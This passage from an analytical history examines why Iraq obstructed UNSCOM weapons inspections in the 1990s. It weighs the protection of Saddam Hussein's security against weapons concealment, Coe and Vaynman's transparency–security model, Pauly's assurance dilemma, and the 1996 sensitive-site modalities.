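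Former officers of the Special Security Organization told the Iraq Survey Group that before searches, Saddam Hussein's son Qusay told them to remove any orders from his father, war plans, staff lists, financial records and anything about the family. Officers took the material home and brought it back after the inspectors had left. *Regime Strategic Intent*, the part of the Iraq Survey Group's 2004 report that deals with Saddam's aims, also lists records of prisoners and of human rights violations, and papers about a "Scientific Directorate", among the hidden material. Apart from the Directorate papers, which might have interested a weapons inspector, the material would have interested people plotting against the regime or seeking to prosecute its members.

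In the 1990s the Washington Institute, an American think tank, pointed out that the concealment mechanism answered to the same organisation that protected the regime, and that Saddam Hussein would want to stop UNSCOM from learning how his security forces worked. It still assumed that he was also hiding weapons. Before the 2003 invasion, the White House cited the Special Security Organization's role as evidence that Iraq was refusing to disarm.

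### Plots against Saddam Hussein

In March 1991, just after Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, all but two of its provinces were in open revolt. A former senior member of the chemical weapons programme told the Iraq Survey Group that the regime was "shaking". The regime sent helicopters to drop sarin, a nerve agent, on rebels around Karbala while coalition troops were still in the country.

The United States then tried to have Iraqis remove Saddam Hussein. In February 1992 The New York Times reported that Congress had heard of a plan for a coup, and in September 1996 The Washington Post put the cost of the CIA's operation against him at $100 million. The June 1996 plot, which coincided with searches of the guards' compounds, was part of this campaign. According to Pauly's *Sanctions with Inspectors* (2025), a study of how Iraq's leaders responded to foreign pressure, the Clinton administration had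 made it known by 1998 that it wanted Saddam gone and would keep sanctions in place while he ruled.

Someone plotting against the president needs to know where he sleeps, who guards him and how the guards communicate. Inspectors in a palace or a guard barracks could learn much of this without looking for it. A former high-level official told the Iraq Survey Group that Saddam Hussein was convinced inspectors could pinpoint his location for American bombers. The official said he refused to let them into a Baath Party headquarters in late 1998 for this reason, not because it contained anything banned.

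The best evidence for Koblentz's argument is the regime's own recordings, which American forces captured in 2003. On some of the tapes, senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime's internal security. These conversations were private and took place years before any of the officials had to justify themselves to American interrogators.

### Deterrence by doubt

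A rival explanation that became popular after the invasion holds that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his weapons but wanted Iran to suspect that he still had some, so he could not allow inspectors to clear him. An Iraqi general interviewed for a study commissioned by the US government gave this idea the name "deterrence by doubt". Saddam seemed to confirm it. Helfont recounts that George Piro, his FBI interrogator, pressed Saddam for weeks until he let slip that he feared an Iranian invasion.

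Iraqi leaders feared Iran. They believed that chemical weapons had stopped its ground offensives in the war of 1980–88, and that missile attacks on Tehran had forced it to accept a ceasefire. *Regime Strategic Intent* names Iran as the main reason Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended. Some of his generals thought he might have kept a secret stock. The Iraq Survey Group found that he had at first encouraged them to think Iraq could resist an invasion with such weapons, and told them only in late 2002 that it had none.

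This evidence shows that Saddam Hussein wanted the weapons, but it is much weaker evidence that he pretended to have them. For a decade, Iraq had denied having them, and Helfont reports that scholars have found no sign of a strategy of deliberate ambiguity in millions of pages of captured records. The general who coined the phrase later withdrew it, saying that Western media reports had influenced him and that Saddam "never signaled the existence of WMD". In a closed meeting in the late 1990s, Saddam told the leadership, "We have nothing; not even one screw."

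Helfont concludes from such records that Saddam Hussein consistently told his subordinates the truth, which conflicts with the Iraq Survey Group's account of mixed messages. The recordings deserve more weight than the testimony of generals in American custody, who had an interest in saying that they never knew what the regime possessed.

The bluff would also have made little sense, because Saddam Hussein would have been accepting sanctions, which he badly wanted to end, to frighten Iran, which he did not expect to attack soon. Between 1998 and 2003 Iraq's leaders regarded Iran as a long-term danger, and the army's chief of staff expected to notice if Iran prepared a large attack. Pauly, who also worked from the captured records, found no new evidence for the theory that Iraq was bluffing.

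Koblentz's explanation fits better with where Iraq resisted. Inspectors regularly visited factories and laboratories, but he found that almost every search Iraq obstructed involved palaces, guard units or security offices. This pattern alone does not show whether Iraq was protecting the president or hiding weapons. UNSCOM chose those places because it suspected them, and Iraq would have resisted there just as hard if the guards had still been hiding missiles. The two reasons to prefer Koblentz's explanation are the tapes and the fact that the Americans found no stockpile after 2003.

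Protecting its ruler does not explain all of Iraq's obstruction. In the first years after the war, Iraq obstructed inspectors because it was hiding weapons, equipment and documents. Some later refusals also had other motives. The director of Iraq's monitoring agency told the Iraq Survey Group that officials seized the Air Force paper on chemical bombs in July 1998 because they feared Iran would use it to claim compensation for its gassed soldiers. The minister in charge of military industry had his staff hide records of illegal purchases of conventional weapons from companies in Russia, Belarus and Yugoslavia.

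Pauly accepts the regime-security argument mainly for the years after 1998, because until then the president's advisers were discussing how to get the sanctions lifted. That date seems too late for the palaces and guard barracks, where the standoffs began in 1996, the year of the coup attempt. But Pauly is reasonable to caution against explaining seven years of obstruction by one motive.

### Coe and Vaynman's model

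In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman turn the Iraqi problem into a general theory of why states seldom agree to limit their weapons. They reason that arms races waste money, so rivals should prefer a deal that preserves the balance of power at less cost. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why they fail to make one, because a state can prove its good faith by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection itself is often the obstacle, since access good enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets that help an enemy. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

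The model has two players, a state that might arm and a state that monitors it, here Iraq and the United States. They are dividing something they both want, worth 1 in each period. Both value the future less than the present, so each multiplies the next period's value by δ, a number below 1. The total value of lasting peace is therefore 1/(1 − δ).

In each period the monitoring state can either end the game with a costly action, such as an invasion or sanctions, or offer the arming state a share. The arming state decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer and then whether to arm in secret. Arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ in each period. Success is immediately obvious. If the attempt fails, the monitoring state detects it with probability τ, which is low with only spies and satellites and higher with inspectors on the ground. This probability therefore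 measures how open the arming state is.

The first condition for a deal is that cheating must not pay. With some of Coe and Vaynman's terms grouped together, it reads:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

The right-hand side is what the arming state expects to gain by cheating. *G* is the difference between its position once it is armed and its position if the other state catches and punishes it. The arming state gets *G* only with probability λ and one period later, and it incurs *k* first.

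The left-hand side is what the cheater stands to lose. *S* is the extra value both states get from the deal compared with what they would have after it collapsed, and it is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward. The cheater loses the reward if its arming succeeds, because everyone then knows, or if its arming fails and the monitors notice. Better monitoring makes the left-hand side larger. The smallest value of τ that satisfies the condition is the lower threshold, *L*, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

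The second condition is that neither state must do better by walking away:

1 + δ*A*(τ) + *R* ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

*A*(τ) is what the monitoring state can expect if it attacks a rival it has been inspecting. This value rises with openness because inspectors see more than weapons. *R* is what the arming state can expect if it expels the inspectors and arms openly. The 1 stands for the current period, which the two sides share before either can break the agreement. If these terms add up to more than the total value of peace, no division can give both states a reason to keep the agreement. The upper threshold, *U*, or security requirement, is the largest value of τ at which the terms do not exceed that total.

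Let *L* be the least information that would reassure the monitoring state, and *U* the most it could have without good enough reason to attack. If spies and satellites cannot provide *L* without the inspected state's help, a deal is possible only when *L* ≤ *U*. When *L* is higher than *U*, any inspection that would reassure the monitoring state would also give it good enough reason to attack.

If inspections instead revealed only whether the state was arming, *A* would not rise with openness. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal would then always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Better monitoring would not harm the arming state, and it would never need to be perfect.

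A result in the online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's article bears directly on how Washington read Iraq's behaviour. In their model, when there is no deal, the arming state keeps inspectors out even though its rival already knows that it is arming, because openness would weaken it in a conflict. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore not evidence either way, in the model, about whether the state is hiding something banned.

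### An example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose Iraq would cheat unless inspectors had at least a 60 per cent chance of detecting an attempt to arm in each period, so *L* is 60 per cent. Suppose also that raising that chance above 45 per cent would require searching the palaces and guard barracks so thoroughly that the United States would rather use what it learned than keep the agreement, so *U* is 45 per cent.

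At 40 per cent openness, Saddam Hussein is safe, but the United States cannot trust him to stay disarmed. At 65 per cent, it could trust him, but he would be in danger. At 50 per cent, he is in danger and the United States still cannot trust him. No level of openness works for both sides, and a more generous offer or a more patient negotiator cannot change that.

Suppose the two sides agree on rules that shield secrets unrelated to weapons. Inspectors may enter any room large enough to hold a missile and take chemical samples anywhere, but they may not copy guard rosters, photograph radio equipment or ask where the president is. The inspectors are as likely as before to detect a weapon, but they learn less about how to kill him. If this raises *U* to 75 per cent, any level of openness from 60 to 75 per cent satisfies both sides, and they can bargain within that range.

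Managed access is meant to keep the same chance of catching a cheat with less risk to Iraq's security. Rules that only reduce access would lower that chance, for example by letting Iraq close a building altogether or delay a team long enough to drive a missile out of the back gate. If the chance of detection fell below 60 per cent, the agreement would keep Saddam Hussein safe but be of no use to anyone else.

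Coe and Vaynman's main example of success is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but officials realised that this would let Soviet inspectors into American factories that made stealth technology and radar. The CIA even recommended having no inspections. The final treaty allowed inspections but protected secrets at key military sites. For a Soviet missile plant, the Americans proposed a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the gate was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both sides knew that this might miss some violations, but it caught enough of them.

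### Applying the model to Iraq

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections in Iraq had to be very intrusive to detect cheating, but that even limited intrusion endangered the president. Cheating was tempting because Iraq had already made chemical and biological weapons, had come close to making a nuclear one and still employed the scientists. Washington could not rely on intelligence agencies to catch it, since only a family quarrel and Kamel's defection had revealed how much they had missed. The inspections therefore had to include the palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work. Coe and Vaynman conclude that no agreement could have satisfied both governments, and that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off between detecting cheating and keeping the president safe.

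The account fits the quarrels over palaces and security offices well. It also explains why Washington kept asking for more access while Baghdad found each request more threatening than the last. It fits less well in other respects.

One difficulty in applying Coe and Vaynman's model to Iraq is that the United States was already using sanctions, air strikes and covert plots against the country while inspectors worked there. In the model, openness is dangerous because it may tempt the monitoring state to start a conflict, which ends the game. Coe and Vaynman treat the American measures as equivalent to an invasion, which keeps the mathematics simple but hides a difference in how useful the inspectors' notes would have been. The American army did not need them to defeat Iraq, but conspirators, or a bomber crew looking for one man, could have used them. Inspections were therefore a severe danger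 to Saddam Hussein personally but only a modest one to Iraq's ability to defend itself. An ordinary government in his place might have opened the same buildings.

The Security Council required Iraq to give inspectors access after the Gulf War, but it was unclear how much of that access Iraq would actually give.

The model also predicts that the arming state will arm if there is no deal. Iraq had four years to do so after the inspectors left in 1998, but the Americans later found no new stocks except some missiles that exceeded the permitted range. *Regime Strategic Intent* judges that Saddam Hussein did not want to risk his progress towards an end to sanctions. In the model's terms, outside pressure may have raised the cost of arming enough to deter him without a deal, in which case Coe and Vaynman have overstated his temptation to cheat.

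Saddam's behaviour in his last months in power also fits the theory poorly. In December 2002, with an American invasion likely, he ordered all Iraqi organisations to open fully to the new UN inspectors. A former senior officer said the Republican Guard was to hold an "open house" day or night and show its records, and even its battle plans, on request. Saddam still took care never to meet an inspector, and once left a presidential site by the back gate as a team arrived.

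This suggests that Saddam Hussein weighed the risk of inspections against other risks and would accept them when refusing looked more dangerous. It also weakens the claim that more transparency would have prevented the war. Iraq cooperated unevenly in the months before the invasion, but UN teams carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, and the invasion went ahead.

These judgements depend on motives that historians have to reconstruct. The recordings cover only some of the regime's meetings. The Iraq Survey Group warned that its detainees feared prosecution, and that many of them blamed people who were dead or had escaped. Saying that Saddam Hussein was hiding his whereabouts was convenient for an official who did not want to admit to hiding anything else. Nor can anyone directly check how much intrusion Saddam would have accepted or how much Washington required. Coe and Vaynman have good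 evidence that he considered intrusive inspections dangerous and that Washington considered anything less inadequate, but the failure to reach a deal does not prove that no deal was possible.

They suggest that a neutral inspector could avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state is complying and keeping everything else secret. In principle, this provides full transparency without reducing security. It works only if the inspected state believes that its enemy cannot infiltrate the inspecting body, and they cite UNSCOM as a case where the enemy reportedly did.

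## The case that Iraq expected no reward for openness

Even an inspector whom Iraq trusted would have needed to offer something in return for its secrets. Paragraph 22 of Security Council Resolution 687 promised to let Iraq sell its oil again once the Council agreed that it had disarmed. According to the online magazine Responsible Statecraft (2023), Tariq Aziz continually pressed Ekéus to have the sanctions removed, and Ekéus replied that Iraq first had to be truthful about its undeclared weapons and factories. Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, argues that Iraq's leaders stopped believing in this exchange. In his account, they admitted only what they thought others already knew, because each admission seemed to bring more punishment, and they gave up on inspections when they concluded that the sanctions would stay whatever they did.

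### The assurance dilemma

Pauly (2025) argues in *The Art of Coercion* that every threat includes a promise. "Disarm or we will punish you" also means "disarm and we will stop". A target that expects punishment either way has no reason to comply, however frightening the threat. The assurance dilemma is that making the threat more believable tends to make the promise less believable. A government that has imposed sanctions, moved troops and denounced its opponent has shown that it will punish, but it has also given its opponent reason to doubt that it will stop.

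Iraq had several reasons to doubt the promise. The United States wanted it to do much more than disarm, so meeting the weapons demands might change nothing. France and Russia were willing to ease the sanctions in stages, but the United States could veto any change. An honest declaration would also reveal weapons nobody had suspected, which might provoke new demands and embarrass the governments that defended Iraq.

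Pauly proposes separating the demands so that partial compliance earns partial relief, controlling allies who might keep punishing the target, and showing the target what its opponents already know. The last would have been awkward for UNSCOM, whose inspectors held back information to test whether Iraq was telling the truth. Iraq could more safely admit something after seeing the evidence, but the admission was then less useful as a sign of honesty.

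### The recordings

Saddam Hussein taped many of his meetings with senior advisers. In a recording from about 19–21 August 1991, he said he had given up his missiles and his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. "They didn't give you anything in exchange, not even a piece of bread," he complained.

Saddam had little right to complain at that point. He had ordered the hidden weapons destroyed only that July and had told no one outside Iraq, so the Council could not have rewarded him for it. On 15 August the Council had also proposed letting Iraq sell some oil to buy food and medicine. Iraq rejected the plan in September because, according to the Iraq Survey Group, he hoped to win international support by claiming that sanctions were starving his people. Still, the recording shows that he doubted the bargain in its first summer.

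Iraq already had a rule of limiting what it admitted. In the spring of 1991 Hussein Kamel told Jaffar, who was preparing the nuclear declaration, to write only about activities "that are known already". Mahdi Obeidi, who ran Iraq's research on uranium centrifuges, recalled in his memoir that Iraq admitted its plans for a centrifuge plant when inspectors presented evidence of them. It kept his laboratory secret by stripping the building to its frame, removing the topsoil and putting up a replica with no traces of enriched uranium. Obeidi at first thought Saddam meant to restart the programme, but by 1993, when the inspectors had removed most of the machinery, he saw the deceptions more as a reaction to foreign pressure.

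In January or February 1995 Aziz briefed Saddam on new questions from UNSCOM about missile imports. Saddam thought Iraq had settled the matter. If people close a file and then start "looking for its key", he said, "this means that it was not closed". Aziz was hopeful about the missile issue, but predicted that once Washington ran out of technical and legal excuses, it would refuse for political reasons to lift the sanctions.

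The discussion on 2 May 1995 was the most revealing, because Iraq had not yet made the decision being discussed. Aziz wanted to admit to a past biological programme, because France and Russia could not defend Iraq while UNSCOM's file had such a large gap. Kamel, who defected three months later, advised against revealing that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons. He suggested asking specialists for another way to account for "the 17 tons", apparently the bacterial growth media that UNSCOM could not trace. Iraq's declaration of 1 July followed his advice not to reveal the weapons.

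After Kamel's defection, Iraq disclosed far more, and UNSCOM responded with the concealment searches. At a meeting in the last weeks of 1995, Vice President Taha Ma'ruf said that applying paragraph 22 was no longer "a technical or legal issue" but a political one. Another vice president, Taha Yassin Ramadan, was sure American electoral politics would prevent it.

Pauly's chapter title, *Sanctions with Inspectors*, comes from Saddam telling his ministers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. Pauly uses the remark to describe 1996 to 1998, but the Iraq Survey Group reported it second-hand in a passage about 2002, as something Saddam had said on numerous occasions. The discussion between Ma'ruf, Ramadan and the others is better evidence that Iraq's leaders already thought this way by 1996.

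In a recording from about late November 1998, Saddam said Iraq had carried out 95 per cent of the Council's resolutions in three years, a figure he attributed to Ekéus. "As for the five percent, it might take another ten years without getting results," he added.

### Albright's speech and the Iraq Liberation Act

On 26 March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the new US secretary of state, confirmed Aziz's prediction. In *Policy Speech on Iraq* (Albright, 1997), she disagreed with governments that wanted to lift sanctions once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. She said Iraq had to comply with every Council resolution that applied to it, which included returning Kuwaiti property, accounting for missing people and ending the repression of its own citizens. She also said the evidence was overwhelming that Saddam Hussein's intentions "will never be peaceful", and offered to talk to a "successor regime".

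Her list had some legal basis, but only for the ban on selling goods to Iraq. Paragraph 22 did not make the end of the oil ban depend on Iraq's general conduct, but Albright did not distinguish between the two bans. She also left Saddam no way to meet her conditions, because she had ruled out any chance of his proving that his intentions were peaceful.

Iraq's UN ambassador, Nizar Hamdoon, protested the next day in *Letter dated 27 March 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (UN Security Council, 1997). He quoted paragraph 22 and wrote that Albright had "frankly admitted the covert United States plan" to use the Council's powers to settle accounts with Iraq. He added that the UN committee in charge had approved only 62 of the 359 contracts for food and medicine submitted under the new oil-for-food programme.

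Ekéus, who was still chairman, later told UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, that the speech was "a clear violation of the ceasefire resolution". He said Aziz had warned him that Saddam could now have little interest in cooperating, since the Americans insisted on his removal regardless of what he did. In an unpublished paper that Pauly quotes, Ekéus called "selling cooperation to the Iraqis" UNSCOM's biggest problem. The strategy could work only if Iraq believed that disarmament would end the sanctions, but lifting them was too politically risky for American leaders. Lee Feinstein, a State Department official, recalled that a hostile Congress would have attacked the administration for any drastic easing of sanctions.

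Ekéus had blamed Iraq more heavily when he left UNSCOM. He said in Arms Control Today's *Leaving Behind the UNSCOM Legacy in Iraq* that the work could have taken about six months if Iraq had decided to give up such weapons for good. The two judgements are compatible. Washington cast doubt on the promise from the start, when President George H. W. Bush said in May 1991 that he did not want the sanctions lifted while Saddam Hussein was in power. But an honest declaration that year would have strengthened the case of governments that favoured relief, and Iraq never tested the promise that way. By 1997 Iraq had ruined its own credibility, and it had good reason to think Washington would not let the Council keep its side of the bargain.

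Congress went further in October 1998 by passing the Iraq Liberation Act, which made replacing Saddam's government a declared aim of US policy. President Clinton signed it on 31 October, the same day Iraq halted all of UNSCOM's work. The signing cannot explain the whole breakdown, because Iraq had already suspended cooperation on 5 August. The CIA later judged only that the Act had "enhanced Iraqi suspicions".

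The Iraq Survey Group puts more weight on two discoveries that summer: the Air Force document on chemical bombs and traces of the nerve agent VX on fragments of Iraqi missile warheads. American tests confirmed the traces in February, and the finding became public in June. Iraq denied ever having loaded VX into weapons, and later tests by French and Swiss laboratories were inconclusive. Amir al-Saadi told his interrogators, "We lost faith with UNSCOM after VX". Early in August Aziz demanded that Butler certify Iraq as disarmed, and Butler refused.

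### The cheater's dilemma

In *Cheater's Dilemma*, the University of Oslo political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues that the Iraqi government had no good option, because further revelations and continued denial both made the Council less likely to lift the sanctions. A blog post, *Harrer on Iraqi WMD*, quotes an example from Gudrun Harrer's book on the nuclear inspections. If Iraq had belatedly declared a filament-winding machine that the inspectors seemed to have forgotten, they would only have asked what else it had left out. "One cover-up led to another, and another," Jaffar wrote.

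Braut-Hegghammer adds that Saddam could not rely on his officials to carry out a decision to be honest. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which a leader depends on subordinates who know things he does not and have their own reasons to disobey. Iraqi officials feared that a new disclosure would anger an unpredictable ruler even if he had authorised it. The Belfer Center's seminar announcement *Cheater's Dilemma* notes that officials kept behaving as if they had something to hide after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995.

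This was partly because officials could be punished both for keeping old weapons files and for letting inspectors read them. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Iraq made weapons scientists sign an agreement in 1996 to hand over any documents they had at home or face possible execution. In 1997 the minister for military industry demanded similar statements, and his staff gave up whole rooms of papers. Yet after inspectors found the Air Force document in July 1998, a court gave the brigadier who had failed to hide it between five and ten years in prison. Saddam then ordered a committee to purge the military industries of records of past weapons work.

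Honest disclosure also required ministries and army units to compare what they knew, and Saddam had arranged his government to prevent that. Kevin Woods, a researcher who worked on the captured records, said that Saddam discouraged senior officers from communicating with each other, according to The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010). At the same event, the historian Amatzia Baram said that Saddam's advisers thought the key to survival was never to give him bad news.

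Pauly accepts most of this but thinks it blames Iraqi mismanagement too much. He argues that the inspectors' governments did not understand why Iraq was afraid to admit things before 1995, and failed to recognise its greater openness afterwards. "In other words, it takes two," he writes. The two accounts differ over what would have helped. If frightened officials were the main obstacle, Iraq's declarations would have remained confused even after a firm promise from Washington. But if the main obstacle was the lack of such a promise, a better-run Iraqi government would have disclosed everything and still been under sanctions.

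The evidence from after 1995 supports both. Fear among subordinates explains why Iraq still looked guilty after the order to cooperate, but not why Saddam himself ordered the purge of records in 1998, after three years in which disclosure had brought more searches and no relief.

### When Iraq did give way

A theory of why Iraq refused should also explain why it sometimes agreed. For each period, *Sanctions with Inspectors* rates how severe the threats against Iraq were and how much reason Iraq had to believe that concessions would end the punishment.

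| Period | Did Iraq make concessions? | Severity of threats | Credibility of assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Yes | High | High |
| 1991–93 | Yes | High | Medium |
| 1994 | No | High | Low |
| 1995 | Yes | Medium | Medium |
| 1996–98 | No | Medium | Low |
| 2002 | Yes | High | Low |

The severity of the threats does not explain when Iraq gave way, because the threats were equally severe in 1991, when it did, and in 1994, when it did not. Assurance, meaning how much Iraq trusted its opponents, fits every period except 2002. But Pauly infers that trust partly from what Iraq's leaders said while they were deciding, so the ratings are not independent of the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

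In 1991 Iraq destroyed its hidden weapons and admitted inspectors. Pauly's rating of the assurance that year looks too high, given what Bush had said in May, but Iraq still had some hope of sanctions relief. Former officials told the Iraq Survey Group that Saddam expected the sanctions to last three years at most. This supports Pauly on the weapons, but Iraq kept lying about them, so hope of relief was not enough to produce an honest account.

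Late 1993 fits this argument better. Iraq had rejected long-term monitoring for two years as a violation of its sovereignty. It accepted monitoring in November, and the CIA later concluded that Baghdad had hoped this would lead to the immediate lifting of sanctions. When relief did not come, Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait in October 1994. On a recording from that month, he told his advisers that the aim was to get the sanctions lifted. France and Russia wanted to reward partial compliance, and he hoped a crisis would widen their split with Washington and London. The Security Council stayed united, and he withdrew the troops.

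In August 1995 Iraq made its largest disclosures, although no one had offered it anything new. Support for sanctions was declining, and in July Saddam had threatened to end cooperation. Then Kamel fled. By 14 August the head of Iraq's monitoring agency had listed the weapons programmes that Kamel knew about and marked which ones Iraq had already declared. Iraq then admitted to the rest. This is strong evidence that Iraq disclosed what it thought others knew. Kamel's flight had reduced its chance of keeping the secrets, so the disclosures are not evidence that the hope of a reward made Iraq honest.

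Iraq's handling of the oil-for-food programme is better evidence of what it hoped for. In April 1995 the Council offered to let it sell $1 billion of oil every 90 days to buy food and medicine. Saddam refused because he thought the programme would reduce the pressure to lift the sanctions entirely. His refusal made sense only if he still thought they might be lifted. He accepted in May 1996, after the economy had reached its lowest point and the disclosures had not brought relief.

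The money also gave Iraq less reason to please the inspectors. The programme earned $4.2 billion in 1997 and continued without interruption after the inspectors left in 1998. Iraq may therefore have stopped cooperating partly because it needed the reward less, as well as because it no longer expected one.

Threats could still produce concessions without any promise in return. On 14 November 1998 Iraq agreed to let inspectors resume work because it feared an American air strike, but within a month Butler reported that Iraq's conduct had made progress impossible. Pauly concedes that his theory fails for 2002, when Iraq readmitted inspectors while Washington was openly discussing an invasion. By then Iraq had no weapons left to give up, and a former senior officer told the Iraq Survey Group that Saddam hoped a clean result would end the sanctions.

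### What the recordings leave open

Many of the recordings have only approximate dates. Pauly places Saddam's remark about the five per cent a week before the inspectors left in mid-December 1998, but his notes date the meeting to about late November. The difference matters in judging whether a belief caused a decision or was used to justify it afterwards.

Saddam was also speaking to people who depended on him and were afraid to contradict him. Blaming American bad faith for his refusals suited him, and his ministers could safely agree. The private discussion of May 1995 is harder to dismiss as a performance, because the advisers recommended different disclosures.

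No recording can show whether Saddam would have believed a better promise. According to The Washington Institute, David Palkki, then deputy director of the archive that held the recordings, said Saddam had thought since the late 1970s that Washington's ultimate goal was to topple him. If so, Albright's speech confirmed what he already believed, and a more generous one might not have changed his mind.

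Washington had its own doubts about what Iraq would do after sanctions ended. Several of Saddam's closest aides told the Iraq Survey Group that he meant to resume weapons work at that point, though according to other testimony he denied it. Pauly emphasizes America's inability to promise relief, but Iraq could not credibly promise to stay disarmed either. Long-term monitoring was supposed to solve that problem by continuing after the oil ban ended. But Iraq had resisted monitoring because it associated inspectors with sanctions, so the Council could not be confident that Saddam would let the monitors stay once he had his oil revenue back.

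### Could better entry rules have been enough?

Rules that kept inspectors away from the rosters and radios of the ruler's guards might have made the searches tolerable if Iraq was mainly protecting him. But if Iraq expected no reward for complying, it would have had no lasting reason to accept even these less dangerous inspections. Pauly's argument implies that the Council also needed to offer sanctions relief that Washington could not withhold after Iraq had complied.

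Iraq's conduct from August to October 1998 is the best evidence on this point. In August it stopped cooperating with the search for hidden weapons but let the monitoring of declared sites continue. The monitoring threatened Saddam far less than the search did and had little to do with the entry rules for palaces and barracks, although the hidden antennas would have given him a reason to object if he had known about them. On 31 October he stopped the monitoring too. He was probably trying to force the Council to act on sanctions, and changing the rules for entering palaces would not have achieved that.

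## Did agreed limits on access work? Sensitive and presidential sites

Although new rules could not settle the quarrel over sanctions, the UN changed the entry rules twice, which allows a rough test of managed access. Until June 1996 there were no standing limits on UNSCOM's searches. After that, special procedures applied to the military and security compounds that Iraq called sensitive. From February 1998 a third arrangement, with diplomats as observers, covered eight presidential compounds. The test is rough because the compounds differed, Iraq had learned from earlier searches, and it accepted the third arrangement while American aircraft were waiting in the Gulf to attack.

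### Before the limits: March and June 1996

The first search aimed at the concealment mechanism ran from 8 to 17 March 1996 and covered 14 sites. Iraq delayed the team at five of them. UNSCOM reported these delays in April, in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996). The team waited more than 17 hours on 8 March, 12 hours on 11 March, about three hours at each of two sites on 14 March, and four hours on 15 March, when Iraq let the inspectors in only after they made it clear that they were ready to give up and leave.

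Tariq Aziz had a different explanation for the delays, which Iraq's ambassador sent to the Security Council (Hamdoon, 1996, *Letter dated 17 March 1996 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*). The first building was the Ministry of Irrigation, and the others trained or housed the president's guards. Aziz wrote that 104 teams had worked in Iraq since the 1992 dispute over the Agriculture Ministry without asking to enter such a place. The Irrigation request also came at 9 p.m. on a Friday, when officials with the keys and the authority had gone home. This might explain a delay of a few hours, but not one of 17 hours or another of 12 hours the following Monday.

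Aziz also denied that anyone could have used the time to remove evidence. More than 50 inspectors with 16 vehicles had surrounded the sites, he wrote, while UNSCOM's helicopters photographed them from above and left only twice, for 20 to 30 minutes, because they were short of fuel. This argument is strong for missiles and launchers, which leave by truck through a gate, but weak for documents, because officials could have hidden a file in another room or wiped a computer without a helicopter crew noticing. According to a Washington Institute chronology, inspectors who got into one site a day late reported that all the important documents had gone. UNSCOM was more cautious. In its account of the five standoffs, it mentioned no suspicious load leaving but said the delays had made it less confident in judging what had been there when the team arrived.

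UNSCOM was already making concessions on entry in this period. On the night of 8 March, Ekéus negotiated entry arrangements for one building with Aziz by telephone. He did the same three days later, when Aziz reached him in London. Iraq kept control of the building during the negotiations.

In June a second team tried to inspect six sites, most of them linked to the Republican Guard and the Special Republican Guard, and Iraq denied it access to four. On 12 June the Council unanimously demanded immediate access in Resolution 1060, but Iraq turned the team away again the next day.

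The June search also showed that the aerial surveillance Aziz had relied on in March needed Iraq's consent. *Letter dated 11 July 1996 from the Executive Chairman* (Ekéus, 1996) gave the Council the chief inspector's account of two military sites south-west of Baghdad, which Iraq had closed to the team since 2 p.m. on 13 June. When UNSCOM's helicopter approached the next morning, the Iraqi pilot on board refused permission to fly over either site. Soldiers then manned an anti-aircraft gun in its path, and minders stopped the inspectors from filming them. Later that morning Iraq allowed the helicopter to fly over one site, but it still allowed no photographs or video of either. The helicopter arrived there soon after 12:30 p.m., when the inspectors had been at the gates for more than 22 hours.

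### The modalities of June 1996

Ekéus flew to Baghdad on 19 June. According to *Why did UNSCOM Executive Director Ekeus agree to the sensitive site modalities?*, a declassified US Department of Defense note, he believed he had no other means of making Iraq comply. Aziz wanted safeguards for sovereignty and security before anyone entered a ministry, a state security building or certain military installations. Ekéus reported in *Lettre datée du 24 juin 1996* that Aziz rejected his first draft of a joint statement and accepted a second with small changes of wording. In the agreed text, Iraq promised immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access to every site, and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's legitimate security concerns.

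At the gate of a guard barracks the two promises conflicted. The modalities, a set of instructions that Ekéus issued to his inspectors, were his way of reconciling them. They had three main terms:

- They covered a "very limited" number of sites. Iraq identified these as belonging to the Republican Guard, the Special Republican Guard and three security and intelligence services.
- Iraq could delay entry for a time while inspectors watched the exits and a helicopter watched from the air.
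- No more than four inspectors could then go in.

The last paragraph provided for a review in light of experience. According to Ekéus, Iraq in return committed itself to admitting inspectors anywhere and let them take samples of documents unrelated to weapons.

Ekéus told Britain's Iraq Inquiry that every Council member except the United States and Britain welcomed the result, according to the inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*. Hans Blix wrote that the Americans saw it as a new limit on rights the Council had granted, and that the Iraqis certainly did too. UNSCOM and Iraq never agreed on the document's status. Richard Butler later called it a unilateral paper by his predecessor, which implies that UNSCOM could change it, while Iraq maintained that it was an agreement between the two of them.

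The delay was the weakest part of the design. An hour at the gate gave officials time to put away a roster of the president's guards, but also a file on missiles, and nobody outside could tell which they were hiding. Watching the exits solved this problem only for things that had to leave the compound. Similarly, limiting teams to four inspectors restricted how much foreigners could learn about a barracks, but also made searching it much slower.

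### The road through a presidential area

The first test came within a month, when Nikita Smidovich, a Russian chief inspector, arrived in mid-July with 34 experts. Iraq let them into one site it considered sensitive. "The other site we were not even allowed to approach," he told reporters, according to The Independent. Iraqi officials stopped the team on its way there on 16 July, saying that the road ran through a "presidential area", and stopped it again on 18 July. Ekéus ended the mission the next day. The modalities dealt with how to enter a sensitive site, so stopping the team on the road broke none of the detailed terms, but it did break Iraq's promise of access to every site.

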